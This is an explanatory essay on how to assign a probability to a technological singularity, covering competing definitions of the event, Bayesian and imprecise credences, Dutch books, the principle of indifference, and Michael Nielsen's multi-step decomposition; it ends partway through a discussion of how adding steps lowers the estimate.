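# How to estimate the probability of a technological singularity when its dynamics are poorly understood

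## What event would the probability be about?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machines drive technological progress so fast that it transforms the world within years or less. In an early printed use of the term, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings from the literature, including accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence and the point where growth starts to slow down. A forecaster who gives "the singularity" a 10 percent chance therefore tells the reader very little unless she specifies which event she means.

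### Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers

Most versions of the idea go back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. But his argument includes no timetable for the explosion itself, and it would still hold if each generation of machines took fifty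 years to design the next.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued from steady gains in computer hardware in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes to it: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. These dates are for the arrival of that intelligence. He expected the singularity itself, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", to follow shortly afterwards.

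The best-known date, 2045, comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The singularity is near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In a question-and-answer page, he said the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He treats human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, as a separate, earlier event. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as putting it in 2029, when he expects a machine to pass a valid Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for a person). The publisher's summary of a later Kurzweil book also gives 2045, but for a different event, in which people connect their brains to AI and become a million times more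 intelligent. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds it unclear why the advances he expects in the early 2030s would not already transform the world if those of the mid-2040s would.

The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's argument so that a doubter can see exactly what to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

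1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. Premise 3 is Good's reasoning, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers put his credence that human-level AI will exist before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", but that estimate applies only to premise 1.

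### Four events that share the name

An equation has a **finite-time singularity** if its value grows without limit as time approaches a particular date. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives the example of 1/(1−t), which equals 10 when t is 0.9 and 100 when t is 0.99, and has no finite value at t = 1. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size. The exponential function 2^t also grows without limit, but it is finite at every date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that only hyperbolic growth produces an actual singularity, though people use the word for any rapid take-off. Chalmers quotes a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of machine superintelligence, in which AI researchers double their own computing speed after two years, then after one more year, then six months, then three. If the intervals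 keep halving, they add up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite.

The literal event, infinite speed, deserves a credence close to zero, because known physics rules it out and no instrument could register it. Data can, however, settle whether each doubling keeps taking less time than the one before. Sandberg complains that critics dismiss the whole subject because infinity is unphysical. But an equation can fit well for decades and fail only near its singularity, when something outside the model intervenes, and the world may have changed a great deal by then.

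**An intelligence explosion** is a proposed mechanism in which AI improves AI, which speeds further improvement, so that years of progress happen in months. To identify one, an observer would need to compare how long gains of a given size took when people did the research with how long they take once machines do it. If the intervals become far shorter without a matching increase in human researchers, the explosion has happened. A forecaster also has to specify which kind of explosion the probability is about. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes one that runs on better software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The software loop could be too weak to sustain itself while one of the wider loops still takes off, presumably more slowly, since factories take longer to build than models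 take to train.

**A jump in economic growth** would show up in ordinary statistics. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) reports Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the agricultural era, and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggests that another change of this kind could shorten the doubling time to a month or even a week. For most purposes, a doubling of world output within a single year would be enough to show that such a jump had occurred. The jump would not require machines more intelligent than people. Sandberg points out that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital can be copied, and a human-level program that anyone can copy might be enough. An intelligence explosion could also conceivably happen inside a few laboratories and take years to affect factories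 and the national accounts.

**A prediction horizon** is a limit on how far ahead forecasters can predict. In its strong form, which Yudkowsky (2007) attributes to Vinge, the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be as intelligent as that mind to know what it would do. The horizon would have arrived if forecasting accuracy collapsed, so that careful one-year forecasts about prices, elections and inventions did no better than guesswork. This is the vaguest of the four events, because the distance to the horizon depends on who is forecasting and what about, but people can still estimate the probability of reaching it. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* compares the situation to a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive trigger, which everybody can predict will be devastating even though nobody can say when it will go off.

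Yudkowsky objects to treating the four as one event with a single probability, because the strong versions of these ideas conflict, even though the modest versions support each other. For example, a forecast that extends today's hardware trends smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the strong prediction horizon, under which such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress outpaces the old trend.

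Human-level AI could also arrive without any of the four. Walsh, a computer scientist, expected machines to pass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years but still thought a runaway improbable, mainly because being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns. Speech recognition systems, for example, did not improve their own learning algorithms as they got better at recognising speech; people improved the algorithms, slowly. Chalmers similarly concedes that if engineers reached human level by copying a brain in software, they would need another method to go further, because a more faithful copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues leave open the possibility that human-level AI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, arriving slowly enough for societies to adapt.

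### The language of probability

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow should regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. To illustrate the arithmetic, the table below gives one forecaster's invented credences as counts of equally likely futures.

| What happens before 2100 | Futures out of 100 |
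|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives | 60 |
| It arrives, and an intelligence explosion follows at some point | 30 |
| It arrives, and the explosion follows within five years | 12 |
| The same, and world output also doubles in a single year within those five years | 3 |

A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given another. Of the 60 futures with human-level AI, 12 have an explosion within five years, so the probability of a fast explosion given human-level AI is 12/60, or 0.2. The chance of an explosion this century is 0.3. She could give either number when asked "how likely is the singularity?", but one can change without the other. News that human-level AI is nearer than she thought would raise the century figure but might not change the five-year figure. An explosion thirty years after human-level AI could count towards the century figure but not the five-year one. Chalmers's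 "soon after" allows for decades, so it is compatible with a five-year figure close to zero.

A *prior* is the credence a person holds before she takes a given piece of evidence into account. Suppose that our forecaster's prior for an explosion this century is the 0.3 from the table, and that she then learns of some warning sign, say a sudden quickening of AI research. She thinks such a sign would appear in 60 percent of the futures with an explosion and in 20 percent of those without. *Bayes' rule* gives her new credence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

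P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Out of 100 futures, the sign appears in 18 of the 30 with an explosion and in 14 of the 70 without. Once she has seen it, she is in one of 32 futures, 18 of which contain the explosion, so her credence rises from 0.30 to about 0.56. One drawback of the rule is that a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever happens. Good was a Bayesian, and according to Gizmodo he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could still change his mind.

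### Why the dynamics count as poorly understood

The arithmetic is easy once the inputs are known, but they are hard to estimate, partly because a singularity has no precedent. Hanson identifies two earlier jumps in growth, and human brains did the inventing in both. Vinge admits that he has "only analogies to point to" when he asks what would happen a month or two after the event, and the one he offers is the rise of humankind.

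Researchers also disagree about how to measure intelligence. Walsh observes that whether its growth is exponential depends entirely on the scale, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails, so he restricts the argument to measures that match intuition reasonably well. He also suggests replacing "intelligence" with a specific capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that rises with it. This helps because people can test programming ability, but whether each capacity they care about would rise with it is a separate open question. Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

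The hardest disagreement is about returns to research effort, meaning how much further progress each gain in ability produces. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, fifty generations multiply intelligence by about 117. Chalmers describes the alternative, in which a gain of 10 percent yields only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5, and so on. Even if that series continues forever, the total gain is only about 21 percent, so a machine could improve itself endlessly without an intelligence explosion. Walsh reads the history of AI as a record of diminishing returns, with easy gains at the start and great difficulty afterwards. Sandberg's review of growth models found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows at what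 point frictions will slow it. Yudkowsky expects an explosion, but he subtitled the last chapter of his long treatise on these returns "An Open Problem".

Forecasters can give very different probabilities because of disputes of this kind, or because they mean different events by "singularity". The second possibility is worth checking first. Two forecasters might accept every line of the table above and still give a journalist different answers about the chance of a singularity. One has in mind Good's explosion, at any time before 2100, and answers 30 percent. The other means Hanson's jump in growth, driven by an intelligence explosion and within five years of human-level AI, and answers 3 percent. The journalist reports a tenfold disagreement between experts. No evidence about chips, algorithms or returns to research could narrow the gap, because the two already agree about all of that. They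 would quickly discover that they meant different events if each had to name the observation that would prove her right. The first would name a record of AI research in which years of progress shrink to months, and the second would name a year in which world output doubles.

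## Can a rational person put a number on something this poorly understood?

Even when a forecaster has defined an event precisely, a sceptic can object that nobody is justified in assigning it a probability. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1920s, mostly over wars, prices and new inventions. Most examples below use a single event, an intelligence explosion before 2100.

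### Credences as prices

The case for numbers starts from the link between belief and action. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's credence by the bets she would accept. Even without a record of past singularities, a forecaster can name a price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if a singularity happens.

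Her prices do have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she answers three questions on different days and gives a credence of 0.1 to an explosion before 2050, 0.2 to one between 2050 and 2100, and 0.5 to one before 2100. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on the whole period for $50, then buys two tickets from her, one on the years before 2050 for $10 and one on the later years for $20. She has now paid $20 more than she has received. If the explosion comes before 2100, she collects $100 on the ticket she holds and owes $100 on one of those she sold. If there is no explosion before 2100, all three tickets are worthless, so she loses $20 either way.

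Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that if a person's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Conversely, if her prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee her a loss.

She could refuse to bet, or she could meet a bookmaker who takes the other side of every bet and hands her a sure gain. So the argument works better as a test of consistency than as a warning about money. She values the same prospect at $50 under one description and $30 under another, which is a mistake whether or not anybody exploits it. Real bets would be a poor test here, since it's hard to say what a dollar would be worth after an intelligence explosion. But the consistency test is also weak. She passes it with a credence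 of 0.03 in the explosion and 0.97 in its absence, or with those numbers swapped, and the theorem doesn't help her choose between the two.

It is harder to avoid taking a position on what is likely in everyday life than in a betting shop. The Uncertain Future was an online tool in which users entered their own probabilities about AI. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defends the exercise by noting that people crossing a road look left and right for cars but do not look up for falling anvils. They have no statistics on anvils, yet they plainly treat cars as the more likely danger.

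But choices like these show only whether a person's credence is above or below some threshold. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would save $50 million if an explosion came. Someone who goes by expected value will buy it if her credence is above 2 percent and turn it down if her credence is below that. So she would buy it whether her credence was 3 percent or 60 percent.

### The case against numbers

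In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk," which can be measured, from "uncertainty," which he thought could not. A firm that knows how often warehouses burn down can insure against fire and treat the losses as a regular cost, but it can't do that for a venture unlike any other. The singularity is a clear case of uncertainty by Knight's definition.

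John Maynard Keynes (1937) reached a similar view in *The General Theory of Employment*, where he described our knowledge of the future as "fluctuating, vague and uncertain". About matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention, he wrote, "we simply do not know". He also accepted that people have to act regardless, and that in practice they behave as if they had done the calculation. His argument and the anvil example can therefore both be right, because his is about whether the evidence justifies a number and the example is about whether behaviour implies one.

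The economists John Kay and Mervyn King revived Knight's distinction in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), using the title phrase for uncertainty that people cannot capture with probabilities, often because they cannot even list the possible outcomes. This is a serious problem for estimating what the world would be like after a singularity, but less serious for estimating whether one will happen. "No singularity before 2100" covers every alternative to a singularity by that date, including those nobody has imagined, so a forecaster can assign probabilities to both outcomes without a complete list.

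Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper complain that the numbers are invented. They think knowledge grows through bold guesses and attempts to refute them, and that a credence with no test behind it adds nothing. Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would amount to making it. This rules out describing the algorithms behind an intelligence explosion in advance, but one can still expect that somebody will find them, just as one can expect a cure for a disease without knowing what it will be. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a narrower objection. They oppose using such probabilities in policy, but don't reject them in principle.

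Popperians have an alternative to weighing probabilities. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing options, criticising them in rough proportion to the importance of the decision, and choosing whichever survives best. This works well when criticism exposes an outright error. But with the $1 million precaution, one critic can correctly point out that the money is wasted if no explosion comes, and another that going without could cost $50 million if one does. It is hard to see how anyone could choose between the two options without some view about how likely an explosion is.

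### Probabilities for events that happen once

The blogger Scott Alexander answers several of these complaints in his post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He first argues that percentages are more precise than ordinary words. Suppose engineers study whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and find a fatal flaw in every planned rocket. Everyone agrees that the team leader may call a landing "very unlikely". But reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 is also very unlikely, and the three probabilities are very different. With percentages, she can choose from a hundred levels of likelihood instead of the perhaps four that ordinary speech offers.

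Alexander then cites Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters that might put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17 percent. Nobody can rerun the presidency a hundred times to check that number, but across many different questions, events the team gives a 17 percent chance happen about 17 percent of the time. An oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would do better in the long run than one who added five points to each. Alexander sees no reason to deny that such a number is the event's probability. If someone still objects, he offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

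This is a good answer to the claim that probabilities for one-off events are meaningless, but it does much less to show that anyone's number for an intelligence explosion is a good one. Forecasters can check their record on impeachments because they learn the outcomes, but an estimate for 2100 can't be checked for decades, and skill at one kind of question might not carry over to the other. Alexander himself says that probabilities about AI are more "lightly held" than those about Mars or impeachment, though he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

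Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to convey how much the person giving it knows. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of heads, and so does a coin you suspect is biased if you have no idea which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence the number is based on can ask. This seems right, but he also claims that a person with "zero knowledge" about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode that goes through his arguments one by one, the hosts particularly criticize this use of 50 percent, and I think they have the better case.

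### Why ignorance does not mean 50 percent

"No information, so 50 percent" relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that you should give several possibilities equal credence if you have no reason to favour any of them. But the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Here are four ways to divide up what could happen by 2100.

| Possibilities, each given equal credence | Credence in an explosion |
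|---|---|
| Explosion; no explosion | 1/2 |
| No human-level AI; human-level AI without an explosion; explosion | 1/3 |
| The same, with the explosion split into Forethought's three types | 3/5 |
| Explosion in one of the eight decades from the 2020s to the 2090s; no explosion | 8/9 |

None of these divisions is silly. A forecaster who applied the principle to all of them would also be open to a Dutch book, because a bookmaker could buy the $100 ticket from her for $34 under the second description and sell it back for $50 under the first.

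Measuring a quantity instead of counting cases doesn't help. Suppose she knows only that, after human-level AI, a decade's worth of progress will take between one and ten years. If she spreads her credence evenly over the time, the chance that it takes less than two years is 1/9, or 11 percent. But she could equally say that progress will be one to ten times as fast as it is now. Taking less than two years means going more than five times as fast, and if she spreads her credence evenly over speeds, the chance of that is 5/9, or 56 percent. Both calculations start from the same ignorance, but the second answer is five times the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a real case from climate science, where the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls are also inversely related.

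One reply is that the choice of description already reflects some evidence. A forecaster who separates out human-level AI, for example, may do so because she thinks an explosion requires it. That is fair, but then her number comes partly from what she knows, not from ignorance alone. People can also rank many possibilities without data. In The Uncertain Future's example, a human colony on Mars is more likely than one on Neptune, which is more likely than a colony of badgers on Neptune, which is more likely than badgers building baseball stadiums there. Alexander similarly says that most people reject 50 percent for AI because they know that most technologies don't destroy the world. So hardly anyone has zero knowledge, and for someone who did, the principle would give several numbers and no way to choose among them.

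### Ellsberg's urn and the case for ranges

If the evidence doesn't single out a number, perhaps a rational person shouldn't have one. A thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 makes this idea attractive. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know the chance of red is one in three. Many of the same people would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", because they know that 60 of the marbles are not red.

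No single set of credences fits both choices, because preferring red to blue implies that red is more probable than blue, while preferring "not red" to "not blue" implies that it is less probable. Yet the choices don't feel like a mistake, and both avoid the bet with unknown odds. Some economists suspect that people are misapplying a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet usually knows something they don't. Some experiments also find the pattern less common than you would expect from its fame.

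The philosopher Isaac Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce take the reasoning behind such cases seriously. They represent a belief by a set of probability functions instead of one. This is called an *imprecise credence*, and people often picture it as a committee whose members each hold an exact opinion that the evidence allows. For Ellsberg's urn, every member assigns red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3.

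Joyce argues for such sets by distinguishing the balance of evidence from its weight. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and someone who has never seen it tossed may both put the probability of heads at 50 percent. The evidence is balanced in both cases, but the first person has much more of it. A set can show this difference, which a single number hides, by giving the first person a credence of exactly 0.5 and the second a range.

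Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose both people started by treating every possible bias as equally likely. If the next toss lands heads, the newcomer's estimate rises from 50 percent to 67, while the estimate of the person who has watched 100 tosses rises only to 50.5. This is a good reply, and it applies to the singularity, because a forecaster can say how far a piece of news would change her estimate. But it doesn't justify preferring a bet on the familiar coin, as people facing Ellsberg's choice want to do.

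*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) is a case against using ranges in place of exact probabilities, but it includes a vivid example of why ranges appeal. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? There are no relevant statistics and no obvious symmetry, so "somewhere between 10 and 80 percent" can seem more honest than any exact figure. An intelligence explosion looks similar, with a few suggestive facts and no settled way to turn them into a number.

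Levi, Walley and Joyce think such evidence can make an exact credence unreasonable. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) notes the philosopher Jennifer Carr's argument that an exact credence is still permissible. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person must have an exact credence.

### A sure five dollars

Elga's argument is about what someone with a range should do. Suppose her credences in an intelligence explosion run from 10 to 80 percent, and someone offers her two bets, one straight after the other:

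- The bet against an explosion loses her $10 if one happens and wins her $15 if not.
- The bet on an explosion wins her $15 if one happens and loses her $10 if not.

She cares only about money, knows in advance that she will be offered both bets, and will learn nothing between them. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

For a person with a single credence p, the bet against an explosion has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, so it is worth taking if p is below 60 percent. The bet on an explosion has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, so it is worth taking if p is above 40 percent. Every p meets at least one of these conditions, so she will never refuse both bets. But for the person with the range, the expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50 for the bet against an explosion, and from −$7.50 to $10 for the bet on one. It seems natural that she may accept or refuse each bet. Then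 she may refuse both and give up the certain $5 she would get by taking both, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

Elga considers three ways she could avoid this. She could always bet at the midpoint of her range, 45 percent, but then she is setting exact prices on evidence that supposedly can't support such precision. She could narrow her range whenever she acts. Elga objects that a person unsure about rain would then become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, though her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Or she could adopt a rule against refusing the second bet after refusing the first. But if she cares only about money, she faces the same choice over the second bet whether or not she was offered the first, so it is hard to see why refusing it would be irrational in one case and fine in the other.

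Elga later conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument fails against one decision rule. A person could judge each option by its lowest expected value across her range of probabilities, taking into account what she will choose later. If she takes the bet against an explosion, she will then take the second bet too, because the pair guarantees $5. If she refuses the first, she will also refuse the second, because its lowest expected value is negative, and she will end up with nothing. So she takes both.

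One drawback of the rule is that people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. A coin puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how this can happen. Suppose the stranger with the bag knows what comes next. He paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes whichever is true, "toothpaste" or "not toothpaste", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and "toothpaste" lands face up. The coin has landed heads if and only if the next object is toothpaste, so her credence in heads, which was exactly 50 percent, now has to match her credence in toothpaste, which runs from 10 to 80 percent. If "not toothpaste" had landed face up, her credence in heads would run from 20 to 90 percent.

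Now suppose she can take a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before she sees the coin, the bet's expected value is $2.50, so she accepts. After she sees it, whichever side is up, the lowest expected value is negative, so she refuses. She would therefore pay up to $2.50 to decide without looking.

Other philosophers reject Elga's demand itself. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that a person with a range can still make reasonable sequences of choices. They add that if his reasoning worked, it would also prove that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets. Their defence is plausible for someone who doesn't know what bets are coming, but less so in Elga's own case, where she knows in advance that taking both bets guarantees her $5. At the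 least, a person with a range needs to consider her decisions together. A city that rejects one plan because an explosion might come, and another because it might not, could be turning down a pair that would leave it better off either way.

### Ranges that refuse to narrow

A very wide range causes a different problem, called *inertia*. If the range runs from 0 to 1, some committee members have credences of exactly 0 or 1, which Bayes' rule never changes. When the committee sees the earlier warning sign, a quickening of AI research that is three times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, the members in between raise their credences but still cover every value between 0 and 1. The range stays the same however many signs appear, so someone who represented complete ignorance this way could never learn anything about the question.

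A range from 1 to 50 percent does change with new evidence. The table below shows how it changes if several independent signs of this kind appear.

| Warning signs seen | Lowest credence | Highest credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 75% |
| 2 | 8% | 90% |
| 3 | 21% | 96% |
| 5 | 71% | over 99% |

The range widens before it narrows, spanning 49 points at the start, 82 after two signs and about 29 after five. This is awkward for anyone who expects evidence to bring agreement quickly, but it is not inertia, because both ends move in the right direction and eventually converge. If years pass without any sign, the top of the range falls instead, and the whole range shrinks towards zero.

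Walley was untroubled by the extreme case, a range from 0 to 1. He thought nobody should expect much from a belief that makes no claims. Ranges that stop just short of 0 and 1, in his view, can still lead to sensible conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that the range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to change the learning rule so that the committee drops members that gave the observed evidence an extremely low probability. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

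These replies rescue the ranges people actually use, but they weaken the original argument for ranges, which was that a range includes every credence the evidence allows and adds nothing else. If a forecaster has to trim the ends of her range before she can learn from new evidence, she needs a reason to trim at 1 percent and not at 0.1 percent. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma, because the ways of escaping inertia appear to create new conflicts with the idea that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. The forecaster who couldn't defend an exact 20 percent now has to defend two exact endpoints. That may be easier, because she only has to say why lower and higher figures are unreasonable, but she still has to use judgement.

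### What "1 to 50 percent" can mean

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2100 at "1 to 50 percent". She might mean this range as an imprecise credence. In that case, she would buy a ticket that pays $100 if the explosion happens for less than $1, sell it for more than $50, and have no settled preference at prices in between. The ends of the range may also be vague, and Lyon (2017) interprets imprecise probabilities as a model of vague credence. If so, she shouldn't care much about the difference between 50 percent and 52.

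She might instead be describing a group of reasonable people whose exact credences differ. An average can misrepresent such a group. Suppose an explosion requires two steps. Half the group gives each step a chance of 1/3, the other half gives each 2/3, and everyone considers the steps independent. Their credences in the explosion are then 1/9 and 4/9, which average 28 percent. Averaging their credences in each step first gives 1/2 for each, and multiplying gives 25 percent. The gap is small here, but it means that the steps are no longer independent under the averaged credences, although everyone in the group considers them independent.

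Or she might have a single credence now and be describing how it could change. Suppose it is 10 percent, and she expects the evidence over the next ten years to move it to either 1 percent or 50 percent. Her present credence must equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, so she must give the move to 50 percent a chance of about 18 percent. The Uncertain Future uses the same reasoning to reassure people who worry that their 5 percent might turn out to be one in a million. Someone at 5 percent should expect her estimate to fall close to zero about 19 times out of 20, once she has learned enough. The opposite surprise is far more worrying, because someone at one in a million should expect to reach 5 percent or higher no more than once in 50,000 cases.

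A listener can find out which of these she means by offering to buy or sell the ticket at $20. If her credence is imprecise, she may decline to do either. If she is reporting a group's views, some members will want to buy and others to sell. If her credence is 10 percent and she expects to learn more, she will sell today.

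## What follows from splitting the singularity into steps?

The range of 1 to 50 percent comes from a real calculation. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), the physicist Michael Nielsen split the singularity into three events:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far surpass people.
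- C: this transforms the world enormously.

If C can happen only after B, and B only after A, then

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(B|A) is the probability of B given A. Nielsen did not argue for particular values. He looked for the lowest and highest that a reasonable sceptic or enthusiast could defend, then multiplied the low ones together and the high ones together.

| Event | Widest range | Moderate range |
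|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Singularity | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

He was most struck that a person as doubtful about every step as he thought reasonable would still give the singularity a 1 in 500 chance. He wrote the post largely to test people who call the whole idea nonsense, and the calculation is useful for that. To reach one in a million in three steps, a sceptic has to give each step a probability of about 1 percent, even though the second and third probabilities are for a world where the earlier steps have already happened.

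Event C is less clear than the other two. Nielsen first described the transformed world as "utterly unrecognizable", then regretted the phrase and told a commenter that C meant humans would no longer be the most intelligent species on Earth. But B already includes that, so on this reading p(C|B) would be practically 1 and the widest range would become 1 to 81 percent. A transformation of the world within years is a further claim and needs its own factor.

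### Do extreme probabilities need special knowledge?

The ranges depend on Nielsen's premise that anyone who gives an event a very high or very low probability is implicitly claiming to understand why it will or won't happen. Putting A at 0.01 would require an insight into human thought, and how it compares with computing, that he believed nobody had. Putting it at 0.99 would require knowing that no hidden bottleneck lies ahead. It would also mean ignoring the chance, which he put at a few percent or more, that civilisation suffers a major setback within the century.

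He supports the premise with experiments on overconfidence. In one from 1960, people who were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes 1977 experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in which subjects were right on 70 to 85 percent of the questions they felt 100 percent sure about. Scott Alexander reports on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that people who claimed a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong were wrong 5 percent of the time, 50,000 times as often as they claimed.

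These results are a good reason to distrust a feeling of certainty, but they don't make every extreme probability a mistake. Alexander points out that the subjects were answering true-or-false questions. A very low probability needs a reason, but the reason can be ordinary. For example, anyone who knows roughly how many tickets are in a lottery can say that a particular ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

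Most people who give human-level AI a tiny probability have no basis for it comparable to counting the tickets in a lottery. Alexander suggests a way to check such a number. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that evolution had finished the hard part of designing a human brain once it had produced a rat's, and that the rest is mainly a matter of scale. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that researchers can build rat-level AI this century. Human-level AI then has at least a 1 percent chance by this route alone, and someone who says one in a million has to explain which of the two figures is far too high. This kind of lower bound is better than Nielsen's because it rests on a specific route to human-level AI, not only on a general duty to be humble.

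### Teapots in orbit and extra steps

One of Nielsen's commenters worried that if ignorance rules out extreme probabilities, it also seems to give a fair chance to "tea-cups in the sky". This is a version of Bertrand Russell's teapot, his example of a claim that nobody can disprove and nobody should believe. Nielsen replied that a tea-cup might well have orbited the Earth at some point, since astronauts take personal belongings into space. But he considered a teapot around Saturn a worse bet than a lottery ticket, because very few spacecraft have gone there, engineers control their weight tightly, and a stowaway teapot would also show up when the craft adjusted its position in flight.

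This answer works for teapots because people know how an object gets to Saturn, and that knowledge justifies a tiny probability. But it also means that ignorance alone never justified the lower bound of 0.1 in his ranges. There is a reason for that bound in the case of A, since brains are physical objects that produce intelligence and many people are trying to match them. There was much less evidence about B in 2011, and "nobody knows why it would fail" is a weak reason to give it a probability of 0.1.

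An anonymous commenter made a more damaging objection. Between B and C one could insert another step, in which the machines care about the physical world instead of withdrawing into virtual ones. If this step and the one after it each get a range of 0.2 to 0.9, the range for C given B drops from 0.2–0.9 to 0.04–0.81. Nothing about the world has changed, and a determined sceptic can keep going. Here is what happens when every step gets 0.1 to 0.9:

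| Number of steps | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 90% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 73% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 53% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |

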